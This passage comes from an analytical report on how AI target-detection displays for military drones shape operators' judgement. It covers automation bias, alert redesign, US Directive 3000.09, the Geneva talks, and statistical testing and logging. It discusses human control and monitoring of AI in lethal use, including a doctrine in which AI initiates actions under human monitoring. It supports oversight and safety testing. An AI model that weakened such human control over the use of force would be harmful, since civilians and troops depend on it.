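In the convoy experiment, giving participants reasons helped when they knew little about the alternative route. The benefit largely disappeared in a second version, where participants had information about both routes. People who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse with the reasons than others did.

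For a label such as "armed person", the software might highlight the long object in the man's hands. This shows the operator where to look, but software that mistook a shovel for a rifle would highlight the shovel in the same way. A written reason such as "rifle barrel visible" would be worse, because it restates the classification as if somebody had observed it.

A display would be more useful if it showed the evidence against the label as prominently as the evidence for it. It could put the frame with the lowest rifle score beside the one with the highest, so that the operator can see what changed between them. It could also name the next most likely class. But some alternatives are far-fetched, and giving them equal space could make an operator hesitate over a real threat to soldiers. The experiments above did not test this design directly, so its value against drone misclassifications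 is still a guess.

Explanations also need screen space and training. Puscas considers them important for weapons that use machine learning, but warns that the added complexity can compromise human control.

### Who should judge first?

A display can show the software's label immediately or ask for the operator's own reading first. Asking first should keep the label from influencing that reading.

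Physicians in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* made the most accurate diagnoses when AI advice came after their own first diagnosis, less accurate ones when it came with the patient's information, and the least accurate with no advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found no such gain from delaying the advice. Their participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from software that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, some participants saw the advice only after they had given an answer that contradicted it. They followed the advice less often than participants who saw it from the start, whether the advice was right or wrong, and overall accuracy was about the same.

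People tend to keep an answer they have committed to. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's, even after the researchers controlled for which answer was right. Asking operators for their own answer before showing them the AI's therefore makes them less likely to adopt its mistakes, but also less willing to change their answer when the AI is right.

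Which of these matters more depends on the alert. An operator who wrongly insists that the long object is a tool will often take another look, but could miss an attack on friendly troops. If an operator has decided that nobody else is near the target and dismisses a correct alert about a child, the child may die. A sensible display could hold back a "weapon" label until the operator has entered "weapon", "tool" or "can't tell", but show possible civilians at once. Delaying the label would be hard to justify when troops are already under fire.

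### Preserving disagreement

When two people, or a person and a program, have judged independently, the display has to handle their disagreements. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a rule in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person decides. They applied it to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions in total, including judgements of medical images and fake videos. In all ten, the rule was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

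The rule worked because people rarely changed their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. The rule required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

Settling disagreements about a strike this way would be risky. When the AI was wrong, the rule did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. Based on the published figures, the rule's advantage would disappear if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of these cases, but most alerts for rare targets are false. And when the AI was wrong and the first person had correctly disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 53% of the time. If drone software called a shovel a rifle and a screener objected, a vote at those rates would overrule the screener more often than not.

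The person deciding on a strike should instead see the disagreement, including who holds each view, when they last looked and whether they had seen the software's label. This would have prevented the drone crew over Uruzgan from blending its own doubts with the screeners' reports. Disagreements take longer to read than a single verdict, so the display should show only those that could change the decision.

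### After an interruption

Operators who have looked away need to find out what they missed. Replaying all the footage is slow and takes their eyes off the live picture. At eight times normal speed, a four-minute gap takes 30 seconds to watch, but a child who crossed a courtyard in four seconds would be visible for only half a second.

A timeline with marked events lets the operator jump straight to a change, provided that a person or the software detected it. Mission commanders had such a timeline in earlier research that used the same simulator as Jei and colleagues. Hughes and colleagues describe a US Air Force project that also planned to show what a drone's software had perceived and decided, either live or afterwards. Such a display could help an operator notice that the software had moved its label from one truck to another.

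Jei and colleagues tried to alert operators to events they had missed. At Texas A&M University, 25 people, mostly students with military training, each commanded a simulated team that used three drones to protect a convoy. An eye tracker followed where they looked on the main map. If they did not look at the relevant area within three seconds of an important event, such as the loss of a drone, the display showed a message, changed a colour or blinked.

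Everyone completed one trial with these cues and one without. Overall, they scored better with the cues on a measure that combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the reporting of late strikes. They also spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar, a median of 13 seconds instead of 19. Of the participants, 88% said they had not noticed the cues.

The improvement appeared only in participants who had the cues in their second trial. Those who had them first did about equally well in both trials. Practice could explain this pattern. If it helped about as much as the cues, the two benefits would add up in the group that had the cues second and cancel out in the other. The researchers suggest that the cues may instead help mainly people who already know the task.

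The cues did not significantly speed up decisions after interruptions. The median time for complex decisions was 7 seconds with the cues and 11 without, but for simple decisions it was 5 seconds with them and 4 without. The participants came from one university, and the researchers note that their score is not an established measure of human performance.

Strong visual alerts often annoy people, and cues that nobody notices probably don't, but a warning that should stop an attack has to be noticed. The system also treated a glance as sufficient, although people can look directly at a change and fail to see it. And it could only draw attention to events the simulator already had data on, while a drone's software might not have detected the child at all.

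### The same picture for the person deciding

A commander who approves an attack should be able to see what the crew sees, with the same marks, filter settings and time delay. Otherwise, two people can discuss "the man by the truck" while looking at different men. Almirao and colleagues wanted operators to be able to share an image's classification with the mission commander and see the commander's own.

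Showing screeners the opinions of senior officers can let rank influence what they report. If Colonel Benton's mistaken view that the Uruzgan vehicles were approaching had appeared on every screen, some screeners might not have reported their doubts. A display can reduce this problem by showing senior officers' opinions only after the screeners have entered their own.

One recent still, a map and the screeners' exact words would be a reasonable substitute for live video when troops can't carry a receiver or get a good enough link. Even a commander with a perfect feed needs the screeners' exact words, since the team behind the Kabul strike had hours of live video and still misread it.

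### Redesigning one alert

Consider an invented alert over a farming district. It shows a cropped still of a man with "armed person, 91%" above his head.

The first improvement is to show the wider scene. The operator now sees a live picture of the field, with an irrigation ditch and a walled courtyard beside it, and the cropped still off to one side. The still is 40 seconds old, so the display gives its age and how far the man could have walked since it was taken.

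Next, the display should replace the verdict with a description of what is visible, "man with a long object", and list both likely readings, a rifle and a farm tool. The 91% score also needs correcting for how rare rifles are in this district. If half of the men with long objects in the software's training images had rifles, but only 1 in 20 here does, a score of 91% means about a 35% chance that the object is a rifle. The display can show this as "about 1 in 3 alerts like this are rifles here", but only if local results support it. Without them, "not tested here" would be better than a number.

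A screener has typed that the object is a shovel and that the man was digging with it seven minutes ago. The display shows this message verbatim under the software's label. If the screener judged independently and has the error rates from the earlier example, this objection lowers the probability of a rifle from 35% to about 6%.

The last addition shows the operator what the system cannot detect. The wall hides most of the courtyard, and the software is not set up to detect children. The original alert shows neither fact, so the operator could take the lack of other boxes to mean that the man is alone.

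| Part of the alert | With time to read | With only seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Live wide view, with the close-up beside it | Live wide view, with the close-up one key away |
| Age | "Close-up is 40 seconds old, he could be 55 metres away" | "Close-up 40 seconds old" |
| Reading | "Man with long object: rifle or farm tool. About 1 in 3 alerts like this are rifles here" | "Rifle or farm tool?" |
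| Dissent | "Screener, 14:32: shovel, was digging at 14:25. Had not seen the software's label" | "Screener disagrees: shovel" |
| Blind spots | "Courtyard behind wall not visible for 6 minutes. Software does not look for children" | "Courtyard not visible. No check for children" |
| Software's reasons | Highest- and lowest-scoring frames | Leave out |

The full version has about 60 words and takes about 15 seconds to read at four words a second, while the short one takes about five. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about uncrewed vehicles. More transparent displays improved their decisions but did not make up for the harm that the shorter limit caused, so giving a hurried operator more to read is a poor substitute for giving them more time.

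Designers should cut the software's reasons first, because they take the longest to check and may only make the label more persuasive. They can cut the frequency next, since in the earlier example both 35% and 91% would justify another look but not an attack. The screener's dissent should stay because three words of it can reverse how the operator reads the picture.

Designers should decide what the short version contains before the mission. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting people choose how much the software revealed made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did. Choosing also takes attention that a hurried operator doesn't have.

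The line about the courtyard should be the last one removed from the display. An operator can see that the man is holding something long, and may well wonder what it is, but nothing else on the screen would remind them that nobody has seen behind the wall.

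## What do governments require of these displays, and how can one be tested?

The main US rule on weapon displays does not clearly require any of the changes in the redesigned alert. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons in which software helps to select or attack targets. It sets three conditions for the interface so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, including which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. It must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and have clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

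These conditions all concern the machine. An alert reading "armed person, 91%" could meet them if the operator knew that the detector was running, that no missile would launch without approval, and which key turned the detector off, but the operator still wouldn't know that a wall hid most of the courtyard.

The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required "traceable" feedback, which in ordinary usage means feedback that people can follow back to its source. The 2023 version requires "transparent" feedback instead, which means feedback that is plain to see at the time. The 2023 version probably gives investigators more to work with overall, even though the new word alone seems to give them less. It added a requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the system's technologies and data sources, and it lists traceability among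 its principles for AI. It gives less to an operator in the middle of a mission, because the "relevant personnel" could be engineers.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text probably still applies. The update must be consistent with the memorandum, which requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. That list does not include traceability or explainability, so the Pentagon could drop both without contradicting it.

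### When a filter is not part of a weapon

The directive applies to armed drones that people fly remotely, so it should cover detection software built into a Reaper's targeting system. It does not apply to unarmed aircraft. The 2023 version also excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", an exclusion the 2012 version did not list.

If the same detector runs on a Reaper and on a small unarmed drone that finds targets for artillery, a child it misses is in equal danger in both cases. But only the Reaper's display clearly has to meet the directive's interface rules. The Maven Smart System has no missiles of its own either, so it raises the same problem on a larger scale. The Pentagon could treat such software as part of the weapons it directs, but the directive's wording also allows it not to.

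CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should close this gap by defining autonomous weapons to include software that commands many drones. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. CSIS points out that such software could soon do this, although people still picture an autonomous weapon as the drone or missile. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions over starting again.

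The CSIS proposal formally defines an autonomous weapon as software that can select and engage targets without an operator, so a program that only decides which images the operator sees would still not qualify. CSIS also suggests covering any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include a filter. The Pentagon would have to adopt that broader reading for the rule to cover most of the software in the earlier sections.

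Even where the directive applies, filters are usually exempt from its strictest review. In that review, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt, but they must still meet the testing and interface rules. Supervised systems that defend bases against incoming objects such as missiles are also exempt from the review. That exemption would probably cover an air-defence system like Patriot, even though Patriot destroyed a US Navy F-18 while in automatic mode.

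According to Lawfare, the directive only determines which weapons need extra scrutiny, though many people, including some inside the Pentagon, mistakenly believe it bans certain weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) likewise notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

Other rules leave similar gaps. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Targeting software could reasonably count as a means of warfare, but states conduct these reviews themselves and rarely publish them. The European Union's AI Act has rules on logging and automation bias for high-risk systems, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

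### The new US targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries the account by Bloomberg, which obtained the document. The doctrine describes a current practice in which a human in the loop initiates actions, and a future one with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

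The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for following the law whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

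In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, another official gave a similar assurance and cited Directive 3000.09, but the directive does not support it. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not mean a human in the loop. A person can meet the requirement by assessing the area and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The officials may be describing practice accurately, but the Pentagon could change that practice without violating the directive.

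Displays would have to meet much greater demands if operators monitored attacks instead of approving them. If software started an attack and gave the operator 20 seconds to object, reading the full version of the redesigned alert would take 15 seconds, leaving five to look at the field and decide.

Under the doctrine, AI is also expected to quickly compare and corroborate target data from several platforms. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check targets against public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might have caught the outdated entry for the school at Minab. But how much corroboration helps depends on how independent the sources are, because three databases that copied the same outdated entry would all agree.

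### What the Geneva talks kept and removed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

The text from the September 2026 session still refers to human judgement, but negotiators removed explainability and traceability. In November 2026, states agreed on a two-year mandate for further talks. Any resulting treaty would then need ratification, so binding rules are unlikely before 2029.

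Losing explainability may matter less than it seems. In the experiments described earlier, explanations sometimes helped people judge a system's advice, but often made them more willing to accept it. Many machine-learning models also cannot produce faithful explanations of their labels, and requiring them might encourage developers to add plausible text instead.

Losing traceability is more serious. Investigators need to know which image, database entry and software version were used to generate an alert, even if no one can explain the model's reasoning. Without those records, they cannot tell whether the detector missed a child or the operator ignored a correct warning.

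The Geneva talks are mainly about weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, so a filter whose user approves every attack is at the edge of their scope. Even a stronger text might have left most targeting displays to national rules.

### How much human control is enough?

Supporters of meaningful human control argue that the Pentagon's phrase is too weak. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version of Directive 3000.09 makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgement is. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the current version an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Without a defined minimum, a force could decide that giving the operator two seconds to view one thumbnail image was appropriate in a busy battle. Supporters want a rule that guarantees the operator enough information, enough time and a real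 ability to stop the attack, even when this slows the force down.

The United States, Russia and India have generally preferred to leave such standards to national policy and existing law. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government argued that no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation. A crew intercepting a missile at sea has only seconds to act and endangers few civilians, while a strike in a town may allow hours. It also argued that more manual control does not always make people safer, since software can guide a weapon more accurately than a person can. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, overruled a correct identification.

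This is a good argument against setting one time limit or level of automation for every weapon, but a weaker one against minimum standards for a particular use, such as requiring a strike display in a populated area to show which places nobody has seen. "Meaningful" is also nearly as vague as "appropriate". A government could adopt the stronger phrase and still approve a poor display, unless it said what evidence would count against a display.

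The political theorist Elke Schwarz makes a deeper objection to both phrases, which imply that a person can judge a machine's output independently. In her view, the system has already shaped that judgement by presenting people as objects to classify, setting the pace, and making it seem natural to act on a flagged object. The technology progressively narrows the room for moral judgement, and putting a person at the end of the process does not restore it. The officer's description of his role in Maven as "Accept. Accept. Accept." fits her account well.

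One reply is that people have always judged distant targets through some intermediary. Over Uruzgan, "children" became "possible children" in radio messages, without any detection software. If every interface shapes judgement, a better one may do less harm, and experiments can measure the difference. In the experiments with pilots, for example, operators looked at different things depending on how the alerts failed.

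Schwarz's argument still holds in part despite this reply. An experiment can show whether an operator noticed a child, but it cannot easily show whether the operator thought of the people on the screen as people, or felt free to refuse. It can also be designed around the wrong question. A trial that scores only "rifle" or "shovel" leaves out whether having a rifle made the man a lawful target. Designers can reduce this problem by letting participants give reasons, ask for more information and reject the choices offered.

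### Turning a requirement into a test

An engineer can't use any of these phrases to determine whether a display has passed. A buyer has to translate each one into something testers can observe, and choose the pass mark before seeing the results.

| Requirement in Directive 3000.09 | What testers could observe | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Readily understandable to trained operators | Whether operators can say, while busy, what the software will do next | An operator thinks a launcher needs approval to fire, but it is in automatic mode |
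| Transparent feedback on system status | Whether they notice that a filter is on or the picture has frozen | An operator reports an empty road with a hide filter switched on |
| Clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | How long they take to bring back the full feed or stop an attack | An operator needs three menus to find the original video |
| Informed and appropriate decisions | Whether they learn the facts that should change the decision, and act on them | An operator approves a strike without noticing a child |

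The last row needs an experiment. Testers can film actors on a training range, so that they know who is present and what each person is carrying. Some scenes should include a civilian who appears briefly near the target. Others should include details that contradict the first impression, such as a "rifle" that turns out to be a shovel or an approaching truck that turns away. The software should miss or mislabel some of these details, as it will in use.

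The test also needs scenes with a real threat and no civilians nearby. Without them, a display that warned of children in every scene would get a perfect score. Operators who wrongly hold back can leave troops exposed, so testers should report both kinds of error.

Trained operators then watch the scenes with either the filtered display or the full feed. Testers should assign the displays at random and give both groups the same time and radio traffic. If each operator uses both displays, differences in skill affect the comparison less, but the scenes must differ between displays and half of the operators should start with each one. Otherwise, improvement from practice could be mistaken for a benefit of the design, as may have happened with the missed-event cues at Texas A&M.

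A third group could have the filtered display and a key that shows the original video. This group would show whether people use the key and whether using it recovers what the filter removed.

Whether a strike would have been lawful is a matter of judgement, unlike the factual question of whether an operator noticed a child. Experienced commanders and military lawyers could therefore review each scene before the test, with all the footage and no time limit. If the reviewers disagree about a scene, testers can still use it to measure what people noticed, but shouldn't mark anyone's decision as wrong.

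An overall score can hide a filter's most dangerous effect, which is to make operators worse at noticing what the software misses. Suppose 100 scenes each contain a child, and the software flags 80 of the children. Operators with the filter notice 76 of the flagged children and 8 of the 20 unflagged ones, or 84 in all. Operators with the full feed notice only 70, but these include 12 of the 20 that the software missed. Testers should report the result for unflagged children as well as the overall result, because a design change that draws operators' attention to unmarked areas might help them notice more of the unflagged children without missing more of the flagged ones.

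### Rare events and realistic boredom

People look harder when they expect to find something. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for tools, and the searchers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1 in 100 did. A display test with a civilian in every second scene could therefore make operators seem much more attentive than they will be on a real mission.

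A test in which civilians are as rare as they might be in practice takes a long time. If 1 scene in 100 includes a civilian, testers need 30,000 scenes to get 300 with civilians, and at 30 seconds each, those take 250 hours to watch. At a rate of 1 in 10, they need only 25 hours of viewing, which a group of operators could share. Testers could run the main comparison at the higher rate and use a smaller trial, with long empty stretches, to measure how much performance drops when civilians are rarer.

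The full feed should be tested the same way. People notice less as a watch goes on, so comparing a filter with an alert person in the first ten minutes of a shift would bias the test against the filter. The comparison should include operators who have been watching for as long as real crews do.

### How many trials are enough?

A short run without errors proves surprisingly little. Suppose that operators notice the civilian in every one of n independent trials. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

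upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If 300 trials produce no misses, the upper limit on the true miss rate is about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of no misses in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it would be even lower. If only 30 trials produce no misses, the true rate could still be about 10%.

| Trials | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses | After one miss |
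|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

These limits hold only if the trials are independent. Three hundred frames of the same child crossing the same courtyard are closer to one trial than to 300. The dependence is less obvious when 10 operators each watch 30 scenes, but a careful operator will tend to do well in all 30. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of trials per operator and r is the correlation between one operator's results. If r is 0.1, the 300 trials count as only about 77, and the limit rises from 1% to about 4%. Recruiting more operators would help more than showing the same ones more scenes.

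Comparing two displays takes larger numbers still. Suppose that 100 operators each watch one scene containing a civilian, 50 with the full feed and 50 with the filter. With the full feed, 46 of 50 notice the civilian, and with the filter, 38 of 50 do. The gap is 92% minus 76%, or 16 percentage points. The usual formula for its 95% interval is:

gap ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who noticed, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The result is 16 ± 14 points, so the filter could plausibly lower the share who notice by anywhere from about 2 to 30 points. Another standard method puts the lower end nearer 1. The trial gives good reason to think that the filter does harm, but the results are consistent with either a small problem or a disastrous one. With four times as many people and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to 9 to 23 points.

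Showing that a filter does no harm is even harder. If 45 of 50 people in each group noticed the civilian, the confidence interval for the difference would run from 12 points worse to 12 points better with the filter, even though a supplier might report that the trial found no difference. Testers should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If people notice 90% of civilians with either display and the acceptable loss is 5 points, each group needs about 445 independent trials for the filter to have an 80% chance of passing.

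Most of the operator experiments described in earlier sections had far fewer participants than that. They can show which designs deserve further work, but a buyer couldn't use them to certify a display.

Statistics can't determine what miss rate is acceptable. A 1% miss rate means missing about 10 of every 1,000 civilians who appear near a target. Governments should state the acceptable rate openly, because an engineer will otherwise choose it by setting a threshold.

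### Asking operators what they know, and whether they changed their minds

An operator can make the right decision by luck, so testers also need to know what the operator understood. One established method, developed by Endsley, is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator about the situation. For a strike scene, testers could ask how many people are near the truck, which way it is heading, and where it will be in ten minutes. They should also ask what the operator has not been able to see, since a filter is most likely to distort that answer.

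Freezing interrupts the task, and the answers depend on memory as well as understanding. If the first question is about children, the operator will look for children for the rest of the session. To avoid this, testers can vary the questions and ask each operator about children only once, near the end. Testers can instead ask short questions over the radio while the mission continues, but answering them adds to the operator's workload.

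To measure how the software influences operators, testers can record each operator's answer before and after showing the software's label. The rate of switching from a right answer to a wrong one has to be calculated from the trials where the operator was right at first and the software was wrong. Suppose the software is wrong in 60 of 200 trials, and operators' first answers were right in 45 of those 60. If they switch to the software's wrong answer 9 times, it misled them in 20% of the cases where it could have. A supplier could report the same 9 errors as 15% of the wrong labels or 4.5% of all trials.

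Whether operators change their minds after approving a strike is at least as important, because the law can require an attacker to call it off. Testers can let operators approve a strike, then introduce a fact that should stop it, such as a child walking out of a doorway or a screener reporting that the supposed rifle is a shovel. They can then count how many operators call off the strike in time. Running the same scene with that fact present from the start would show whether having approved the strike made operators less willing to accept the fact.

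### What a log should keep

Test results apply only to the conditions tested, so governments also need records of what happens in use. A useful log would contain the video received, the filter settings, the software version and every detection, including those below the alert threshold. It would also record what appeared on each person's screen and when, along with their messages and key presses, all timed by the same clock. Without such a record, the investigators of the Uruzgan strike could not determine what headquarters had known.

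Storage is rarely a good reason to leave out the received video. The team in Kabul followed the car for eight hours, and video of that length takes up 18 gigabytes at 5 megabits a second. Uncompressed high-definition video of the same length takes up about 5.4 terabytes, so a drone might keep full-quality frames only around alerts and decisions, plus a random sample from the rest of the flight.

The random sample lets reviewers measure misses, which checking alerts cannot reveal. If they examine 300 randomly chosen minutes without alerts and find no overlooked civilians, at most about 1% of such minutes are likely to contain one, which could still be 100 minutes in 10,000 minutes of unflagged video.

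A draft US law would require systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of "target selection data and logic", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the text in June 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's path through Congress uncertain.

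Recording near misses would be especially valuable because public inquiries mostly follow deaths. If an operator cancels a strike after spotting a child the software missed, engineers should learn about it. The log also has to include people's actions, because a record of the software's selection logic wouldn't show that a pilot had failed to pass on a screener's message.

Detailed logs could also make people more guarded. A screener who expects investigators to read every word may describe everything as "possible", making the reports less useful to the commander. Forces can reduce this risk by using routine reviews to improve the display and reserving disciplinary inquiries for serious misconduct.

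### Review after fielding

A display that passed its test can become unsafe when the software, the terrain or the enemy changes. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring to identify changes to a system's design or surroundings that make more testing necessary. It also makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for standards for collecting data after a system enters service.

Repeating a large human trial after every update would be impractical, since Maven was updated about every six days on average during its first ten months of supporting Ukraine. Engineers can instead run each new version automatically on a stored set of scenes and compare its errors with the previous version's. The 2012 directive called for such automated regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. A new human trial is necessary only if the display changes or the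 software starts making different kinds of mistakes. For example, a version that finds more trucks but no longer marks people beside them should trigger a new trial, even if its overall accuracy has improved.

Some evidence suggests that this follow-up is weak. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Six reported that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after it entered service.

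Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps towards the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. Ten projects are also too few to describe the whole programme. Even if they had been a random sample, 3 out of 10 would be compatible with a true share between about 7% and 65%. The guidelines come from a memo and are not binding. The office that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

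The Senate bill would have the operational test office check that these systems work in realistic conditions, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. With a third of its current budget, the office would struggle to run trials with hundreds of operators and might have to rely more on suppliers' own results.

The Pentagon also moved to cut its civilian-harm staff in 2025, a year before its targeting doctrine gained new material on reducing civilian harm. A 2022 plan had expanded this work by putting specialists in military commands to advise on operations and look into reports of civilian deaths. Their work matters for displays because the software, the operator and the screener may all have missed the same person. Relatives or journalists may then be the first to report the death, as happened after the strikes in Somalia and Kabul.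 Unless someone in the military compares their account with the stored video, the strike goes into the system's records as a success.
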